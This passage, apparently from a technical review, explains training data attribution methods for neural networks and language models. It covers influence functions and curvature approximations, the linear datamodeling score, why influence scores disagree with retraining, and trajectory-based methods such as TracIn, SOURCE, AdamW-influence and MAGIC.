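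### Scoring every document

Even after H⁻¹q has been computed, searching the whole training set would require a gradient for every document. Grosse and colleagues note that this would cost as much as pretraining the model, which meant millions of dollars in 2023, and that a simple implementation would recompute the gradients for every query.

They tried two ways to reduce the computation. One was to compute gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that ranked highest under a version of BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. This takes little computation, but it misses training text that influenced the answer without sharing its words. It also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference between two lists of influential documents may come from the search formula.

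The other was to process many queries together, computing each training gradient once, using it for every query and then discarding it. But a query gradient is as large as the part of the model it covers, so only a few fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues instead stored a rank-32 approximation of each layer's query gradient, which is a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this takes 640,000 numbers instead of 100 million. The approximation hardly changed the scores, and it let hundreds of queries share one pass. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find as many highly influential ones as the word filter did.

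A third approach is to store compressed gradients on disk and reuse them. A full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes and is slower to read from disk than to recompute, but a compressed gradient of 4,096 numbers takes up only 16 kilobytes. Answering a new query then becomes a search for similar vectors, which existing software can do quickly. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a dataset of a billion tokens, Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC with a fifth of the GPU memory.

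*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that supports both stored gradients and scoring on the fly. Scoring on the fly keeps only the scores, so it needs no compression and little storage, but queries that arrive later require another pass. On a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, the library could handle models with up to 72 billion parameters using gradient similarity and up to 14 billion using EK-FAC.

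### Whether better curvature gives better scores

The influence formula is an approximation for deep networks, so a more accurate Hessian doesn't necessarily give more accurate scores. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 8 × 8-pixel images of digits and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which takes models trained on random subsets of the data and computes the rank correlation between their actual outputs and the outputs predicted by the attribution.

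More accurate curvature approximations gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss-Newton with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences were larger in deeper networks and smaller late in training. However, the approximations that distorted the matrix most did not always harm the scores most. For a network with eight layers, the table shows how much each of the four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total matrix error and the total loss of LDS.

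| Step | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After ten passes through the data, or epochs, the Gauss-Newton approximation caused most of the loss in accuracy, as expected when a network still fits its examples poorly. By 1,000 epochs it had little effect. Developers usually stop training a language model before it converges, so the early result may be more relevant, but the networks tested were too small to confirm this.

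There is less evidence for language models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared attributions for 50 queries with the outputs of 400 retrained models. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. The gap can't be attributed to curvature alone, because only TrackStar compressed its gradients. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached 0.983 on the same test, so even EK-FAC, the better of the two single-checkpoint methods, missed most of what was predictable.

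Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction when they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients in GPT-2-type models. They tested whether the method retrieved training sentences with a known property, rather than whether it predicted the outputs of retrained models, so their result does not necessarily contradict the digit experiments.

A poor estimate of the inverse Hessian can also be worse than none. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, tested how well several methods found 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000 conversations, using a model with a billion parameters. On a precision measure where 1 is perfect, gradient similarity, which doesn't use the inverse, scored 0.631. DataInf, which estimates the inverse with a quick formula, scored 0.152, lower than BM25 at 0.292. On a second task, tracing facts to training examples, the scores of gradient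 similarity and DataInf were much closer.

### Two routes around the inverse

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual question and ask how training on the model's output would affect its loss on the training documents. The influence formula gives some support for this, because the Hessian is symmetric and so qᵀH⁻¹g equals gᵀH⁻¹q. Their method, DABGO, takes ten steps that make the output more likely in one copy of the model and ten that make it less likely in another. It then ranks training documents by the absolute difference between their losses under the two copies.

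This requires no training gradients, only two loss calculations per document, but it has to repeat them for every query. It still partly relies on the inverse, because the steps divide each parameter's gradient by an estimate of that parameter's curvature, which amounts to inverting a diagonal matrix. Because the ranking uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether a document made the output more or less likely.

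Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models by taking one training step on the top-ranked documents and measuring how much the probability of the output changed. With ten Wikipedia documents, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar, whose result was about the same as for random documents. This test may favour documents with large gradients, which TrackStar's normalisation is designed to discount. Retraining provides stronger evidence. Retraining without DABGO's top documents raised the loss more than retraining without those of the other methods, but the comparison covered only four outputs.

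In Influcoder, Kachler and colleagues train a small text encoder to imitate influence rankings. They first compute gradient similarities for a sample of queries and training examples, using only the gradients of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning. They then train the encoder so that the cosine similarities between its text embeddings reproduce the resulting rankings. Scoring a document then takes one pass through the 68-million-parameter encoder. This was 35 times faster than using LoGra on the 4-billion-parameter target model and 18 times faster than using it on a 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in. Counting set-up time, Influcoder was faster overall than LoGra on the stand-in after about 25,000 examples.

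In the search for toxic conversations, the trained encoder scored 0.646, close to the 0.659 of LESS, the best gradient method. Some of that score probably reflects ordinary similarity of meaning, since the same encoder scored 0.544 before it had learned any influence rankings. The rankings it learned to imitate contain no curvature correction, so it has the same weaknesses as gradient similarity. Its accuracy also drops considerably on kinds of text missing from its training sample, which is a serious limitation for a pretraining corpus drawn from the whole web.

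## Why influence scores and retraining disagree in deep networks

A better approximation of the influence formula is useful only if the formula predicts what retraining would do. The two agree closely for logistic regression but often disagree for deep networks. The formula explains only part of the disagreement, because retraining is itself a flawed standard.

### Predicting outputs from the training data

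The query's loss after training is a function of the weights given to the training examples. Ilyas and Engstrom call the task of approximating this function without any training "predictive data attribution". The influence formula gives a linear approximation, using the function's slope at the point where every weight is 1.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted the second function to real training runs instead. They trained a network on a random half of the training set and recorded its margin on the query (the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class). After repeating this many times, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training examples were in the subset, with each example coded 1 if included and 0 if left out. This regression is the datamodel, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. A penalty pushes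 most of the coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks predicted worse than one fitted to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

The networks were small image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Each took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so training 300,000 took about a week on eight GPUs. The same networks were reused for every query, since recording the margin on one more image takes almost no computation.

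On new random subsets, the predictions had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset, even though training a network is far from a linear process. Ilyas and colleagues also removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen instead for their apparent importance to the query, and the datamodels predicted the change in margin with a correlation of 0.96. For a fifth of the 300 test images they examined, the datamodels identified fewer than 40 training images whose removal would make networks misclassify the query, while the best alternative method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300 images.

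Nobody can train 300,000 large language models, so datamodels are mainly useful for showing that additive scores can predict the effects of training data, and for evaluating methods that need less computation.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to extend the datamodel test to any attribution method. The LDS is the rank correlation, across random subsets of the training data, between the sum of a method's scores for the examples in a subset and the model's output after retraining on that subset.

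Suppose that for four subsets a method predicts changes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the query's loss, and retraining gives 0.05, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3. The predictions rank 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the true changes rank 1, 4, 2 and 3. The differences in rank are 0, −1, 0 and 1, and their squares sum to 2. With n subsets, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus 6 times this sum divided by n(n² − 1), so here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

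A random ordering of four subsets would score at least 0.8 one time in six, so a real test needs many more subsets. Park and colleagues used 100, each containing half the training data. They trained five networks on each subset, averaged their outputs, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries.

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the errors. This matters in practice because Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not even of the right order of magnitude. The LDS also gives every query the same weight, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, makes a good LDS a different goal from recovering the scores themselves. If one query's scores are ten times as large as another's, the same relative error contributes a hundred times as much to the total squared error, but the two queries count equally in the LDS.

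The use of random subsets is a further limitation, because dropping examples at random mostly tests whether many small effects add up correctly. A method could do well on this test and still be wrong about the document it ranks highest, or about a group of similar documents that a random draw would rarely remove together.

When Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023, TRAK scored much higher than the other methods that need only a few trained models, including earlier versions of influence functions and methods that compare gradients or internal representations. They tested image classifiers and BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. On average, TRAK matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. The comparison somewhat favoured TRAK, because the number of small scores it changes to zero is set by maximising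 the LDS on a set of trained models.

Two years later, Ilyas and Engstrom ran a harder test. They removed a random 1% of the training data and predicted the loss of one specific model instead of an average. On CIFAR-10, the existing methods reached an LDS of about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, they did no better than random guessing. MAGIC, which follows the whole training run, scored 0.96 and 0.97 on these tests, so the effects were predictable even though the existing methods predicted them poorly.

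### Larger networks, less reliable scores

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, studied when influence scores become inaccurate. They began with networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on the Iris data set of flower measurements. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also lower in deeper networks, whose loss had higher curvature. Approximating the inverse Hessian made little difference in these networks, so most of the error came from the influence formula itself.

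Influence scores also agreed less with retraining in larger image networks. On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the small convolutional network from the 2017 study, 0.51 for LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.69 for LeNet to 0.36 for ResNet-50. Each figure comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images, so the numbers are rough. For the small network alone, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it.

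Koh and Liang had checked only the training images with the highest scores. Basu and colleagues also tried images at the 30th percentile of the scores, and the correlations dropped considerably. Part of this drop is expected because these images have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. Still, the drop means that Koh and Liang's 2017 result provides little evidence of how well the formula ranks ordinary examples.

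Their largest experiment, on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, also cast doubt on the retraining. They removed one image at a time and continued training from the existing parameters for two more epochs. The resulting changes in loss had correlations below 0.15 with the influence scores. Then they trained the original network for two more epochs on all the images, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect of that size, so the retraining had mostly measured the effect of the two extra epochs.

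### Five differences between the formula and retraining

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile, but Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) noted in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the reason remained unclear. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They go from retraining to the influence formula in five steps and measure how much the network's outputs change at each one. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether the influence scores or the retraining is at fault.

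| Step | What changes | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins at the trained parameters instead of random ones | The formula |
| Proximity | A penalty, equivalent to damping, keeps the parameters near their trained values | The formula |
| Non-convergence | The model's own predictions replace the training labels | Retraining |
| Linearisation | A straight line replaces the model's curved response to the removal | The formula |
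| Solver | An approximate inverse replaces the exact one | The computation |

The warm-start difference arises because a network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and two training examples, with losses ½(a − 1)² and ½(b − 3)². Training from a = b = 0 ends at a = 1 and b = 3. If we remove the second example and retrain from zero, b stays at 0. If we continue from the trained parameters, b stays at 3, because the remaining loss doesn't depend on b. The influence formula also predicts no change, since the second example has a gradient of zero once the model fits it perfectly. The formula therefore matches continued training, but only retraining from zero shows what the model would have been like without the example. Basu and colleagues found that the two kinds of retraining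 gave similar results, so the size of this difference probably depends on the network.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalizes moving the parameters away from their trained values and so suppresses real changes along flat directions of the loss. Bae and colleagues compare this penalty to taking only a limited number of training steps after removing the example.

Influence scores and retraining can disagree when the original model hasn't converged. Suppose a model is a single number w, trained with loss ½(w − x)² on 400 numbers, a hundred each of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The minimum is at w = 4, but training stopped early, at w = 3. If we then remove one of the 10s and continue training until the model converges, w rises by 0.985, to about 3.985. Removing the 10 lowered the minimum by only 0.015, and the rest of the movement comes from finishing the training. The influence formula at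 w = 3 predicts a change of −0.0175, which has the right sign and nearly the right size for the effect of the removal, but would look badly wrong to someone who took the retraining as the truth.

Bae and colleagues therefore regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect. The same problem explains the ImageNet result. Retraining from scratch for the same number of steps as the original run avoids this problem, but takes far more computation.

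### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then asked which quantity the formula does approximate. Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let w_s be the parameters at which training stopped, yᵢ(w) the network's output on training example i, and z the example to remove. The PBRF is the w that minimises

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(yᵢ(w), yᵢ(w_s)) − εL(z, w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_s‖²

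The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line estimate of that loss made from the old output. For the squared error ½(y − t)², D is ½(y − y_s)², where y is the new output and y_s is the old one, so the true label t drops out. For the usual classification loss, the first term is equivalent to training the network on its own earlier predictions. The second term raises the loss on z, with ε = 1/N corresponding to full removal. The third term is the damping, which penalises changes to the parameters.

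When ε is zero, the minimum is exactly at w_s, wherever training stopped. The model therefore doesn't need to have converged, although the original derivation of the influence formula required it. In the example with 400 numbers, the PBRF without damping moves w by −0.01754, almost the same as the formula's −0.0175.

The PBRF describes how the trained model would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its predictions and parameters as close as possible to their current values. This is the further training that Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the formula with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation to the influence for retraining. Because this influence is a derivative, it can still be wrong about a large change.

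The table shows the Spearman correlations between influence estimates and three ways of removing an MNIST training image.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

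Bae and colleagues removed only 20 random images in each experiment. With so few, unrelated quantities often have correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction, so the first column is consistent with no relation, but the last column clearly shows one. Across their experiments, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence steps also changed the outputs much more than the linearisation and solver steps did. For a small language model with two transformer layers, trained for ten epochs, the non-convergence step changed them the most. Developers usually stop training large language models before convergence too, so the same may hold for those models, but nobody can rerun their training often enough to check.

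Basu and colleagues blamed depth for the disagreement, but Bae and colleagues found no strong relation between depth and any of the five parts. Tong and colleagues attributed much of TRAK's error to its linear approximation and almost none to its shortcut for leaving out one example. Their finding concerns a different comparison from Bae and colleagues', because they linearise the network's output rather than its response to the removal, and compare the result with an ideal model that has reached its minimum.

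The usual influence-function algorithms approximate a definite quantity, the PBRF, which gives researchers a target for testing a new solver or curvature approximation. Bae and colleagues also argue that finding mislabelled or influential examples doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining, which seems right. But they derived the PBRF from the approximations in the formula, so the close agreement between influence scores and the PBRF partly follows from the PBRF's definition. A high influence score doesn't establish a claim about retraining, such as "the model would not have given this answer if it had never seen this document."

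### Random variation between training runs

Even perfect retraining would leave a problem, because two runs on the same data usually produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output

The average and the variance are over training runs. The first part is the reducible error, which a better attribution method can lower. The second is the irreducible error, which is the same for every method because it is unrelated to the data.

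Suppose the query's loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example raises its average from 2.00 to 2.01. A method that predicts exactly 2.01 has no reducible error, but a single retrained model will typically differ from the prediction by 0.1, ten times the effect of removing the example. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

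Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A method can correlate poorly with it even when the method predicts the average effect correctly. They found that common attribution methods approximate the distribution of leave-one-out results well, given enough runs. Their objection to using single retraining runs as a standard weakens some of the evidence against the formula, including the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch.

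They propose that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outcomes changes when an example is removed, instead of the outcome of one run. The change can be a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If the query's loss is 1 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half, and removing an example makes it 2 in every run, the mean doesn't change, but the variance falls from 1 to 0 and the Wasserstein distance is 1. When the LDS averages over runs, it measures only how well a method ranks changes in the mean, so it would count this example as having no effect.

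Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such an example in a regression with one input variable, where removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal should reduce the variance while leaving the mean almost unchanged, and retraining confirmed that it did. These experiments are small, but the distinction could matter for a language model, since a document might make an answer more consistent between training runs without changing how probable it is on average.

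The same paper gives a new justification for the influence formula that doesn't assume the loss has a single minimum. If training runs long enough with a suitably shrinking step size and settles in a local minimum, the derivative computed by following the training run converges to the influence formula plus a part along flat directions, which the formula ignores. On a small regression task, the correlation between the derivative and the formula reached about 90% late in training, and the ignored part hardly affected the predictions. The proof doesn't cover models whose training stops early, and if the run settles at a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions, the derivative grows without limit.

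### Removing groups of examples

Many questions about training data concern groups, such as all the documents from one website. The influence formula scores a group by adding up the scores of its members, but the true effect of removing many examples together is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the sum of individual influence scores on logistic regression, where the formula's other assumptions hold. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the formula fail by choosing examples with similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same query. The sums were often far from the true effects in size and usually too small, but they ranked the groups well,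 with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.86 for naturally occurring groups, each consisting of the sentences one worker wrote in a language data set.

The sums are too small because the formula keeps the curvature of the full data set, as in the earlier example with four numbers. Koh and colleagues worked out the case of k identical examples in a linear classifier. To a good approximation, the effect of removing them on the classifier's score for a test example is

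summed influence / (1 − kh)

where h is the share of the curvature in their direction that each copy supplies. With h = 0.09, removing one copy has 1.1 times its predicted effect. Removing ten copies has ten times the predicted sum, because they supplied 90% of the curvature. The actual effect of removing all ten is therefore about 91 times that of removing one.

If the training data contain ten copies of an example, removing one barely matters while the other nine remain, so each copy has a low score even if the group is essential to the prediction. Ranking groups by their summed scores can fail for the same reason. Koh and colleagues built artificial data in which the groups with the largest effects didn't have the largest sums, and other data in which the sum had the wrong sign. They couldn't explain why the sums worked so much better on real data sets, and they left open whether this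 would also be true for deep networks. In experiments by Bae and colleagues on a small network, the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data.

The underestimated sums show a flaw in the formula. Hidden duplicates are a problem for leave-one-out retraining too, because retraining without one copy would show the same tiny effect that the formula predicts. Even a formula that matched leave-one-out retraining perfectly would miss the effect of the whole group. Sindlinger and colleagues list this problem, along with the noise between runs, among the reasons why researchers increasingly doubt that leave-one-out effects are the right target. The problem matters in practice for language models because web text is full of copied passages.

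Training on random subsets handles duplicates better than leave-one-out retraining does. Suppose a model's output is 1 if its training data include at least one of two identical documents, and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out retraining assigns each document an effect of 0, because the other copy remains. In random halves of the data, the average output is 1 when the first document is present and 0.5 when it is absent, because the second is present half the time. A datamodel therefore gives each document a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the true effect of removing both.

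## Differentiating through the whole training run

The influence formula uses only the final parameters of a network and treats them as a minimum of the training loss. But training is a series of small updates, and one can differentiate through all of them. Leaving an example out of one update changes the parameters slightly, and every later update shrinks, stretches or rotates this change. Following the change to the end of training gives an estimate of the example's effect without assuming a minimum or inverting a Hessian.

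### The SGD-influence formula

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) works this out for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters with the average gradient of a small batch of examples. The paper compares the real training run with a counterfactual run that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves out one example's gradient. The difference between the two runs' final parameters is that example's SGD-influence.

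Suppose the run uses the example once, in a batch of B examples, with a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. Leaving out the example's gradient g shifts the parameters by (η/B)g. At the next step, a shift of Δ changes the batch's gradient by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The update therefore turns Δ into Δ − ηHΔ, or (I − ηH)Δ, and the same happens at every later step. Multiplying the final shift by the query gradient q gives

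change in the query's loss ≈ qᵀ (I − ηH_last) ⋯ (I − ηH_next) (η/B) g

From right to left, the factors are:

- g, the example's gradient when the run used it. The model may have fitted the example much worse then than it does at the end.
- η/B, the strength of the example's push on the parameters. Learning rates usually fall late in training, so later examples push less.
- One bracket for each remaining step, which describes what later training does to the push.
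- q, the query gradient at the final parameters.

With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the shift by 0.9. After 100 steps, only about 0.003% of it remains. With a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 0.999 and 90% remains. Training therefore erases an example's effect quickly in sharply curved directions and preserves it in flat ones. With a curvature of −1, the factor is 1.1 and the shift grows almost 14,000-fold. The influence formula gives an example the same score regardless of when it appeared in training.

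If a run uses an example many times, the effects add up. When the curvature h and the example's gradient stay constant, using the example at every step gives a total effect proportional to η(1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …), which approaches 1/h. LiSSA uses the same series to invert the Hessian. The influence formula is therefore the special case in which curvature is constant and training runs long enough for the series to converge.

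Hara and colleagues compute the scores by going backward through the run. They start with q at the last step, take its dot product with the gradient of each example in the batch, multiply q by (I − ηH), and move to the step before. One backward pass scores every training example for one query, but it needs the parameters from every step. These would take up about 40 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters trained for 10,000 steps.

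In the first tests, Hara and colleagues trained networks with two layers of eight units on 200 examples, then retrained them without each example in turn. They measured how well the estimates agreed with the retraining results using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.75 for SGD-influence and 0.54 for the influence formula on census data, and 0.45 and 0.27 on images of 1s and 7s. Their error bound for networks grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little for a long run, though the actual error may be much smaller.

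### TracIn and SOURCE

TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), leaves out the brackets. Each time the run uses an example, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient at that step. The sum of these products estimates how much the query's loss fell during the steps that used the example. In practice, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step, and it requires only ordinary gradients.

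A TracIn score therefore doesn't predict how the model would have behaved without a given example. Suppose a model is a single number w that starts at 0, with training loss ½(w − x)² and a learning rate of 0.5. Every training example, and the query, has x = 1. The first example moves w to 0.5 and lowers the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.125, three quarters of the possible improvement. If ten more identical examples follow, leaving out the first changes the final w by only 0.0005. Garima and colleagues see this difference as an advantage when the data contain copies, because leave-one-out retraining misses their joint effect. TracIn is reasonable in such cases as a way to share out credit.

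Their main test also didn't remove any training examples. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by how much each one influenced itself. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model on which the exact backward calculation had been used by then had about 300,000 parameters. The paper's method, SOURCE, approximates the effect of later training. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For a direction with curvature h, a segment of K steps at learning rate η contributes (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h, instead of the 1/h in the influence formula.

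With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this is about 1 for a curvature of 1, the same as the plain inverse. For a curvature of 0.01 it is 9.5, while the plain inverse is 100. The run was too short for the parameters to move far in the flat direction, so the example could not have had a large effect there. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, gives nearly the same values, 0.9 and 9.1. Damping can therefore approximate the effect of limited training time, and the derivation gives a value that researchers otherwise choose by trial and error.

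Segments can also represent separate stages of training. Each later stage shrinks the effect of an example from an earlier stage by a factor of e^(−ηKh). To use the influence formula instead, we have to pool the data from all stages and assume that the model is at a minimum of the loss on the pooled data.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC. With a single training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions on the tasks they compared, the largest of which used a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. Its advantage was clearest where the influence formula's assumptions fail most. When they trained networks for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn.

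### Formulas for SGD and models trained with AdamW

SGD-influence follows the updates of SGD, but developers train most language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradient is always 100 therefore moves about as far per step as one whose gradient is always 0.01. Removing an example also affects later steps, because its gradient would have stayed in both averages.

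Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, identify this mismatch as the largest correctable source of error. Their method, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the batch gradient and then follows the resulting changes in the parameters and in both running averages. It needs about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence. To test it, they dropped one example from one training step, reran the rest of training along the same path, and measured the change in loss on held-out text. The table shows the Spearman correlations between predicted and true effects across 50 examples.

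| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The improvement comes from matching the influence method to the optimiser used in training. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with SGD instead, at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05.

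Even the corrected formula becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises, because it treats each training step as linear. Suppose the loss is w⁴/4 and w is 1, so the gradient is 1 and the curvature is 3. If removing an example has shifted w by 0.1, the linear approximation predicts that the gradient rises by 0.3, but it actually rises by 0.331. At a learning rate of 0.1, this gap of 0.031 adds an error of 0.0031 to the predicted w in the next step, compared with 0.00031 at a learning rate of 0.01. A higher learning rate also makes the original shift larger, and the gap grows roughly with the square of the shift.

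More of these errors accumulate when more training remains after an example is dropped. Few accumulate when the example is dropped near the end of the run, and in small image classifiers AdamW-influence then ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. For GPT-2, longer training lowered the correlation more at a higher learning rate. Doubling the number of training examples, and so the number of steps, lowered it from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 10⁻⁵.

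The best Llama result is therefore less encouraging than it looks. Deng and colleagues trained on 512 examples for one pass, at a learning rate so low that the model can't have changed much. When they fine-tuned the same model in an experiment on selecting training data, they used a rate 80 times higher, 4 × 10⁻⁵. At practical rates, the correlation could well be below 0.28.

### MAGIC and exact metagradients

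AdamW-influence also approximates the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix and, for language models, follows only random subsets of the parameters. MAGIC avoids both approximations by computing the derivative exactly. It gives each training example a weight that multiplies the example's gradient whenever the run uses that example, then differentiates the trained model's loss on the query with respect to these weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metagradient for the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as these weights or the learning rate.

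For plain SGD, the metagradient is the same sum that Hara and colleagues wrote down in 2019, apart from its sign. By 2025, researchers could compute it exactly for any optimiser, in models with billions of parameters. The main obstacle had been memory, because differentiating through the whole run in the standard way would mean storing terabytes of intermediate results, even for a digit classifier.

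REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, stores only a few states of the training run and recreates the others when it needs them. They fix every random choice, so restarting from a saved state reproduces exactly the states that followed it. REPLAY divides the run into k segments, saves the start of each, and then does the same within each segment, beginning with the last. It steps backward through the smallest segments, deleting each state when it is done with it. This takes about as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs, where T is the number of steps, and stores about k log_k(T) states. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is about four runs and 30 stored states instead of 1,000.

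An exact derivative is useful only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that its metagradients were often infinite and generally of little use, so they modified the training procedure. One problem with Adam-type optimisers is the square root of the running average, whose slope becomes infinite as the average approaches zero. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the root. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores can't include the effect of any data used in those steps. MAGIC thus explains models whose training was adapted for it, and it may not work on a model already trained in the usual way.

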